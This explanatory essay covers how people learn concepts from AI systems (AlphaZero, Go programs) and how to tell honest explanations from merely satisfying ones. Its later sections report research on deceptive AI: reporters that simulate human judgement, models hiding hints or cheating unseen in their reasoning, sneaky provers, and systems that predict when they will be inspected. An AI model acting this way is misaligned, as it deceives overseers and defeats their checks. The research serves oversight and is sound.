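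In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a simple formula applied to a model's original activation could predict about half of what sparse autoencoders missed, so that half was probably not random noise. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. This suggests that larger autoencoders won't be enough, though a different tool might do better. If several very different methods all failed on the same part of a model, concepts that people lack would become a more plausible explanation. Researchers would still have to try teaching people that part from examples, because people may be able to learn a concept that no tool can name.

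## Can people learn concepts found in a machine?

Trying to teach people a machine concept can show whether they can learn it, even if nobody can say what the concept is. Researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind did this with AlphaZero, a chess program that started with only the rules and became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its activations and turned them into puzzles for four of the world's best players. They first described the work in a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023). The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives fuller scores.

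### Finding a concept before knowing what it is

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a chess position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and chooses the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues wanted to know what distinguished the chosen continuation from the rejected ones.

They assumed that the network represents each concept as a fixed list of numbers, v, much like a feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Multiplying each number in v by the matching number in an activation h, and adding up the results, gives a score, v · h, for how strongly the concept is present. They then searched for the simplest v that scored the preferred continuation higher at every step:

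minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · h⁺ₜ ≥ v · h⁻ₜ for every t.

Here h⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the preferred continuation, and h⁻ₜ is the one t moves into a worse continuation. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. (The gap between the two scores also has to exceed some minimum, because otherwise a v made entirely of zeros would do.)

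Suppose activations had only three numbers. The preferred continuation gives (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 1, 3), while the worse one gives (3, 1, 2) and then (2, 2, 2). Only the first number is higher in the preferred continuation both times, so the method chooses a v that ignores the other two. In the real network, one of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 numbers. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality.

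Researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training by using positions in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. One version was only slightly stronger, with an expected score of about 61% against the other.

### Which concepts are worth teaching?

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help another network. For each one, they collected positions that fitted the concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this training helped the student more than training on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

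The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

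The novelty score is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It shows that a concept fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in grandmasters' games, so a familiar idea could pass if AlphaZero often used it in positions that people rarely reach. The researchers also found that AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than human games, but the largest difference at any layer was about 5% (8,269 versus 7,857).

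### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players had held a world chess title. Each studied three or four concepts, which varied by player. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Because the final puzzles were new, they were a practical test of understanding as well as memory. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

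| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These figures are from the journal version. In the preprint, the fourth player's final score is 44% (7 of 16). In both versions, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total apparently covers all three rounds, so each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

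In one puzzle, the grandmaster plays White's ninth move by putting a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

The seemingly pointless detour matters because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more vulnerable. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which are usually worth six together. White is better afterwards despite the lost material, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

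In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first round. After studying AlphaZero's continuations, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones. The researchers say the concept seems to involve exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve where one's own pieces stand. They admit that this description may not capture it fully, and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

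The preprint also describes a concept that players did not learn. In one of its puzzles AlphaZero pushes a kingside pawn to g4, and in another it pushes a queenside pawn to a4. A player who sees only a few examples like these has to work out what they have in common, and may reasonably get it wrong.

### How strong is the evidence?

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. If study had no effect and each of the 10 changes in score was equally likely to be up or down, at least 8 would be improvements about 5% of the time. The journal article makes the result look more certain by reporting an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. But each change is a whole number of puzzles, and any set of 13 such changes that fits the reported results has a standard error of at least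 0.32 by the usual formula.

The lack of a control is a bigger problem. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) acknowledges that the players never attempted new puzzles for a concept they hadn't studied. They may have learned only to look for the sort of move a chess engine would choose. Schut replies that top players already work with engines all the time, and that learning this would still be useful. Both points are fair, but in that case the players would have learned a general habit rather than the concepts the researchers extracted. Including puzzles for unstudied concepts in the final round would help show which they had learned.

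An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, even though another move might be nearly as good. A player might also find AlphaZero's move for a different reason, and the scoring could miss something a player had learned. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

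The researchers call their result a proof of concept, which seems right. The result makes it plausible that experts can learn something from a network even though nobody has managed to put it into words, but it doesn't show how often this happens or exactly what the experts learned.

### New concepts or new combinations?

The grandmasters described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural", though players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. They were surprised to see both used in a position where neither seemed called for. In another puzzle, most players would capture with a rook to continue the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

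A new concept can be made of familiar ones. In chess, a fork is an attack on two pieces at once, and anyone who knows what an attack is can understand it. The word is still useful because it names a pattern that players can learn to recognise quickly. AlphaZero's concepts might be similar, but if people can build them from ideas they already have, they are not alien.

Earlier research also suggests that chess programs and people share many concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between the program's representations and human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The overlap may shrink deeper in a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster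 level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

Schut compares the problem to translating the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, though "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth" give some idea of it. She tried to explain AlphaZero's concepts in the same way, by linking them to ones that people had already labelled. For example, she linked the concept behind the bishop puzzle to "space" (roughly, how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces. But the full network contained 29% of all possible links, so a single link does little to show what a concept means.

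### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Chess players had used strong engines for decades before AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's influence is hard to isolate. In Go, however, superhuman programs arrived suddenly. In 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

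The quality of Go players' decisions had been fairly stable until a free program of the new kind appeared in early 2017, according to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises research on Go. By the researchers' measure, quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. In South Korea, Go players who were in the army, without access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. This suggests the program caused the improvement, though soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

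Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined whether players had also become more original. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, they found much more innovation in openings between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. Novelty and quality tended to rise together. *Computers and chess masters* takes this as a sign that the programs helped players devise their own strategies.

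Copying could explain part of this. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero far more often since 2017. A move that is new to human Go may therefore have been copied from a program. Researchers also tend to use Go programs to judge the quality of moves, so a player who memorises an opening that a program rates highly will score well without understanding it. Researchers could test for understanding by looking at how well players respond when an opponent leaves the memorised sequence.

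Even the best Go players have closed only a small part of the gap between humans and machines. No human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, but AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### Passing on a machine's strategy

A controlled experiment makes it easier to see what people learn from a machine and whether they would have found it anyway. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, recruited 1,155 people online to play a game in which they made ten moves through a network of points. Each move won or lost some points. A cautious player could win 200 points a move, for a total of up to 2,000. But a player who accepted three early losses of 50 could reach moves worth 400 each:

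7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

People rarely discovered this because they hate to start with losses. A simple AI program found it after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

The researchers divided the players into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first-generation players were AI programs. Later players could choose someone from the previous generation to learn from, based on average scores. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and then tried on their own. All of them solved new networks afterwards, so memorising the moves would not have helped.

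Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy on their own, and four others learned it from that person's example. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, which started with AI programs, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the programs had gone. In each later generation of the mixed groups, about 30% to 50% of people described the strategy in writing, although nobody had explained it to them.

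This is better evidence than the chess study's, because the all-human groups show what people would have done without the machine. But the concept was much easier. Anyone can understand "accept early losses to reach bigger gains", and people missed it because they seldom tried it. In pilot tests with strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves, people couldn't learn them well enough to pass them on. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast their result with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

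### Michie's standard for a machine that teaches

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning by what people could learn from it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises his three standards. In weak machine learning, a system makes better predictions as it gets more data. In strong machine learning, it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. In ultra-strong machine learning, it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying only the training data.

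*Learning to Play* (2026) classes AlphaGo as weak by this standard, like most modern machine learning. The AlphaZero study is harder to classify, because the grandmasters seem to have learned from the program, as ultra-strong learning requires, but neither the program nor the researchers stated a rule. Michie assumed that a system would have to put its knowledge into symbols before it could teach, but the study suggests that good examples may sometimes be enough. However, the study did not compare the grandmasters with players who had studied the same positions without AlphaZero's continuations, so it can't show that the grandmasters met Michie's standard for improvement.

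Stephen Muggleton and other researchers have tested Michie's idea with programs that learn logical rules from examples. For instance, a program given enough facts about families might learn that X is Y's grandparent if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y. People can read such a rule and apply it to a family they have never met. According to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), the first successful demonstration of ultra-strong learning used such rules as explanations.

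### When an explanation makes people worse

Giving people a machine's rule can also harm their performance. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-player games, with or without explanations derived from a program's rules. Some explanations helped people do significantly better than those who learned alone, but others made them do significantly worse.

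The researchers explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation can fall outside it if learning the rule means considering more possibilities than working memory can hold, or if following the rule takes more effort than solving the problem directly. In noughts and crosses, "make two threats at once" is easy to remember and use. A complete rule for winning three moves ahead would have to cover many possible replies, and a beginner who tried to follow it might play worse than one who just looked at the board.

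Michie had a similar idea, which he called the human window. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes it as a balance between how much a program has to store and how much it has to calculate. Nobody could memorise a table of the best move in every chess position, even though using it would take almost no calculation. A short program that searched every continuation would be easy to write down but would need more calculation than anyone could do. People need something in between, such as a few general rules and a little calculation.

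Teaching in the right order can help people learn a difficult idea. Once they have learned one part, they can treat it as a single item when they learn the next. In another experiment, step-by-step explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a way to sort a list by splitting it in two, sorting each half and merging the results. Someone who already knows how to merge two sorted lists has much less left to discover.

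However, experts had written the explanation templates in all these earlier systems, so people did part of the teaching. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether language models could take over that part. It concluded that their explanations were not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a method for choosing what to find out next.

### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's continuations but couldn't ask about them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how the program responds, which would help them understand why it had rejected their ideas. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people through conversation, which it calls agentic interpretability. The model would track what a person knows,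 offer help without being asked, and adjust its explanations as the person learns.

Their example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk, teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. AlphaZero might introduce a concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone, and answer her questions. If she got one wrong, it could try to find out which part she had misunderstood and set an easier puzzle about that. This kind of teaching would suit a concept that nobody has managed to explain in a sentence, like the one behind the bishop puzzle.

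So far this is a proposal, and it would be hard to test. Two students would have different conversations, so researchers could not easily tell whether one learned more because of the method, the student or a lucky choice of example. Conversations also don't produce a single explanation that other people can examine, though the model could write a summary at the end. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach may miss important behaviour if a model is trying to deceive people, and they recommend examining the model's internals directly when the stakes are high.

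An honest model could still teach the wrong thing, because a model can use a concept well but describe it badly, as Gemma did when it gave misleading synonyms for its new words. Testing people with chess puzzles provides some protection, since a player who has learned a false description will probably choose bad moves. But the test works only if someone other than the teacher can tell which moves are good.

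Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes replace human students in these tests. This would be much cheaper than recruiting grandmasters. The AlphaZero researchers had already used a network as a student to select their concepts. But a lesson that works on a model may not work on a person, just as asking for "a lack answer" worked on Gemini but would puzzle a human student.

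## How can people tell a true explanation from one that merely satisfies them?

A chess player who learns a false lesson from a machine will start losing games. Someone who asks a machine about something nobody can check gets no such warning, and a false explanation may satisfy her as well as a true one. Training can increase this risk, because engineers often reward models for answers people like, and people can't penalise mistakes they don't notice.

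### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. The AI then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

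The video can still show a diamond after a thief has taken it. If the predictor correctly forecasts such a video, its calculations must somehow reflect the thief's tampering. This information about the tampering is latent knowledge, which the model uses but doesn't include in its output.

An obvious way to elicit the predictor's information is to add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Researchers could train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. They would hope to get a direct translator, which restates the predictor's information in human terms, but they might get a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

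| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect false picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

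People can label the first three cases correctly. Both reporters get all three right, so they receive the same training score. They differ only on the fourth case, which a person would label incorrectly. Including it in training would reward the human simulator for repeating that mistake.

Researchers could stage some perfect thefts and label them as thefts. That would catch a reporter that imitates someone who has seen only the video. But a reporter that imitates a person who knows about the staged thefts would still pass, and then fail on any trick too complicated for people to plan. Christiano and his colleagues also don't want to rely on extra cameras, because people would have to keep adding them to protect the diamond from their own AI.

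Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this result. They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes),

where P is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. An honest AI can therefore be wrong, but it always gives the answer that its model makes most likely.

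Suppose the people who check the AI's answers make no mistakes during training but would make some on harder cases. Training may then produce an AI that imitates the checkers if the method doesn't favour one equally capable AI over another. If the checkers make predictable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally will imitate them.

The first result doesn't show how likely an AI is to be dishonest, and a method that looks at activations as well as behaviour might avoid the problem. But the proof assumes that the AI and the people share concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Friedl and colleagues leave that difficulty out, so the problem may be harder than their proof suggests.

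### Getting models to reveal what they know

Researchers have had some success with models they trained to hide information. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" language models that made systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared. Linear probes of the middle layers often still tracked the correct answer, according to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026). On one measure of how well a probe separates true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89% of what was lost when the model answered falsely, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training data.

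The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a related approach to the diamond problem. It tries to tell whether the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there or because of tampering. Mallen and his colleagues tried a method of this kind, which flags answers the model reaches in an unusual way. It rated a randomly chosen untruthful answer as more suspicious than a truthful one 95% of the time.

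In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. Another AI then tried to guess the secret using various tools. The best techniques in every setting relied on writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its activations.

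In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to train honesty by telling a small model how gullible its evaluator was. The model had to judge claims such as "3 + 4 = 8". It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and s points for agreeing with it. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in each prompt described it. They then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who gave no points for agreeing with wrong sums (s = 0). The model agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

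The result is encouraging but fragile, since three of the nine training runs failed. The task was also much easier than the diamond problem. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earned more than agreeing with it, so a large part of the training rewarded honesty directly. Nobody could train a model this way on thefts that no person can detect.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and used them to score their methods. A probe that scores well may be tracking the truth or what a well-informed person would believe, which differ only where that person would be wrong. *MechELK* (2026) proposes altering the features that seem to hold a model's knowledge to see whether its answers change. That could show that a feature affects the answer, but not whether it represents the truth or the well-informed person's belief.

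The dishonest reporter may also be hard to recognise by looking inside it. One way to catch a human simulator is to test whether the reporter is suspiciously good at predicting people. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses solutions entered in a contest, points out that a reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator that would do badly on such tests.

### When does a simplification still explain?

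Even a perfectly honest machine would have to simplify, so people need a way to tell a good simplification from a false explanation.

Science relies on many statements that are strictly false. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". In *True Enough* (2017), she argues that they help people understand because they highlight features that matter and depart from the truth in ways that don't, at least for the purpose at hand.

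In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt puts more emphasis on what scientists can do with a theory. With the gas law, that includes knowing without calculation that the pressure in a sealed can will rise in a fire.

The size of the law's error depends on the conditions. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of about 1 bar, roughly that of the atmosphere, which is right to within 1%. For the same amount at the same temperature in a 0.1-litre container, it gives about 250 bar, but the real pressure is about 67 bar because much of the gas has turned to liquid.

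This suggests that a simplified explanation should help its user answer correctly the questions she will ask, and should come with a warning about where it fails. The gas law meets both conditions for someone who fills party balloons and knows that the law breaks down at high pressure. It would mislead an engineer who used it to design a carbon dioxide fire extinguisher without knowing that gases can liquefy.

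The same conditions apply to explanations of AI. Suppose a developer told a cardiologist that EchoNext gives high scores when an electrical signal takes too long to spread through the heart. This might be a fair simplification of a more complicated calculation. She could test it by editing an ECG to shorten the delay and running the program again. If the score stayed the same, the explanation would fail the most obvious test. If the score fell for most patients but not for those with pacemakers, she could still use the explanation as long as she knew about the exception.

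The warning is much harder to give for an AI model than for a gas. Physicists have more accurate theories that predict when the ideal gas law will fail. Interpretability researchers usually have no more accurate account of the model to check their simplification against, so they have to find where the simplification fails by testing.

### Can people trust a model's written reasoning?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can seem to explain the answer when it doesn't. For example, a model might say it identified where a photo was taken from the trees and the light, when it actually read the location from data stored in the file. Everything it wrote about the trees could be true, but it would still be a false account of how the model found the answer.

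In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very probably used the hint, and an accurate account of its reasoning would have said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. NLAs detected suspicions of being tested that Claude had not written down, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

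Written reasoning can still reveal a great deal. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for another's cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalised the second model for writing about cheating. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so its reasoning looked better but was less informative.

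Reasoning can also become unreadable. Arun Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote passages that neither people nor AI judges could follow, then returned to clear English for the final answer. Claude models were an exception. Accuracy fell by 53% when he allowed only the readable parts of the reasoning, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped the model.

Reasoning that looks readable may still skip steps that a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on maths, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models the first few steps of a correct solution, then a few more, and measured how often these models could finish the problem.

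More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). Differences in the length of the reasoning explained little of this. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a strong model doesn't have to be hard to follow. The readers in this study were small language models, and people may need different steps.

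Users of the leading commercial models often can't read the original reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. Important information can also be lost in the summarizing.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Engineers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a strong model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes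 as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

The researchers then set up a game between the strong model, called the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on data that included the latest sneaky solutions, so the same tricks rarely worked again.

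In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but gave 9 × 5 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All its arithmetic was correct, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake.

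After training, the model solved many more problems, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as accurately as those it wrote before training. But its accuracy improved only half as much as with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

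People also seemed to catch fewer sneaky solutions as training went on, which would be worrying if a dishonest model learned the same tricks. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The game also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, so the method may not work if the checker is far weaker than the machine it checks.

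Kim and Lee avoided losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. On a set of school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and convincing was right only 22.3% of the time.

They did not test the translations on people. They also call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, which is a much weaker standard than matching the solver's reasoning. A translator could replace the solver's argument with a neater one and still count as faithful. That is fine for a student who wants to learn why the father is 45, but it would be no use to an engineer investigating how the solver works.

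It is also hard to guarantee that a verifier will reject every false solution. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a program can learn to reject all false solutions to most problems of a given kind. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data contain them all, any other solution is an example of a mistake. But when problems have many correct solutions and the data contain only one for each, a solution missing from the data may be either wrong or correct.

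### More confidence without better judgement

People are easily satisfied by details that explain nothing. In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and some of the explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. This information made bad explanations more satisfying to people with no training in neuroscience and to students taking a course in it, but not to experts.

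Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with language models. They showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how certain the model was, using phrases such as "I'm not sure", people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

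An explanation can also increase trust in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose people accept 80% of a model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. They now trust the model more but are no better at spotting its mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that when people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were, explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not those were correct.

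Training a model on people's approval can make its mistakes more persuasive. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers under time pressure before and after this kind of training. Like the human simulator, the model learned to give answers people would believe, but it got no better at the tasks. People accepted its wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

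### Explanation as an exchange of reasons

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect an explanation to match a model's internal workings. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers point out that people trust one another without inspecting each other's roughly 100 billion neurons. Instead, people ask for reasons, challenge them, and notice if the answers change from one day to the next. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way. For instance, a user might ask what the system would say if an assumption changed, or why it said the opposite yesterday.

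Some writers accept that a model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with how it produced its answer, but argue that people aren't so different. Psychologists have found that people often invent plausible reasons for their choices without realising it. On this view, human explanations are useful because other people can test them.

The argument is convincing when people can judge the reasons without knowing where they came from. If a mathematician finds a proof in a dream, her colleagues will judge it by its steps. Engineers can likewise check an AI's argument that a bridge design is unsafe, so it could be just as useful even if the AI had reached its conclusion in some other way.

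A plausible explanation is less convincing when the question is about the AI itself. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's income as the reason, when it was really responding to her postcode. Low income might be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it wasn't the reason here. Asking the model whether a higher income would have helped may only produce another plausible answer. The bank should instead change the income on the application and rerun the model, then do the same with the postcode.

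Questioning also works badly against a human simulator. The simulator would answer every question about the vault from a consistent picture of what a person would believe, so cross-examination might never expose a contradiction. Chater and Myers acknowledge that a system could pass all their checks and still be deceptive, and they think research on internal mechanisms remains important for safety. They want people to question AI systems both before release and in everyday use.

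### Checks for a listener who cannot judge the content

A listener who can't follow an explanation can still test what depends on it. The table lists the main tests and where each is likely to fail.

| Check | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a random sample of cases, however expensive that is | How often the system's reports are wrong | Rare errors, or a system that can tell which cases people will inspect |
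| Change the stated cause and run the system again | Whether the stated reason affected the answer | Causes that nobody can change separately |
| Use the explanation to predict new cases with the system switched off | Whether the listener can use what she has learned | Cases very different from those in the test |
| Reward a second system for finding mistakes | Flaws that the listener would have missed | Mistakes that both systems make, or that she can't recognise even when someone points them out |
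| Examine the activations | Whether the system represents something it hasn't reported | Probes that track human opinion instead of the truth |

Formal proof checking is more reliable than any of these, but it works only for precisely stated claims. Teaching people a concept and then testing them can work even if nobody has put the concept into words.

A second system is most useful when finding a mistake is difficult but recognising it is easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. If a critic points out that a summary leaves out the main character's death, anyone can check the story. But if the critic says step 40,000 of a calculation is wrong and the first system says it is right, a listener who can't judge that step still doesn't know which to believe.

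Random inspection requires the least understanding. The vault's owner doesn't have to follow the AI's plans to open the door and have a jeweller examine the diamond. If the AI's reports were wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 60 random inspections would all miss it would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%.

Sixty inspections without an error would be good evidence that the reports are wrong less than 5% of the time. But if one report in 1,000 were wrong, 60 inspections would find no errors about 94% of the time. The owner would also learn very little if the AI could predict when she was going to open the door.
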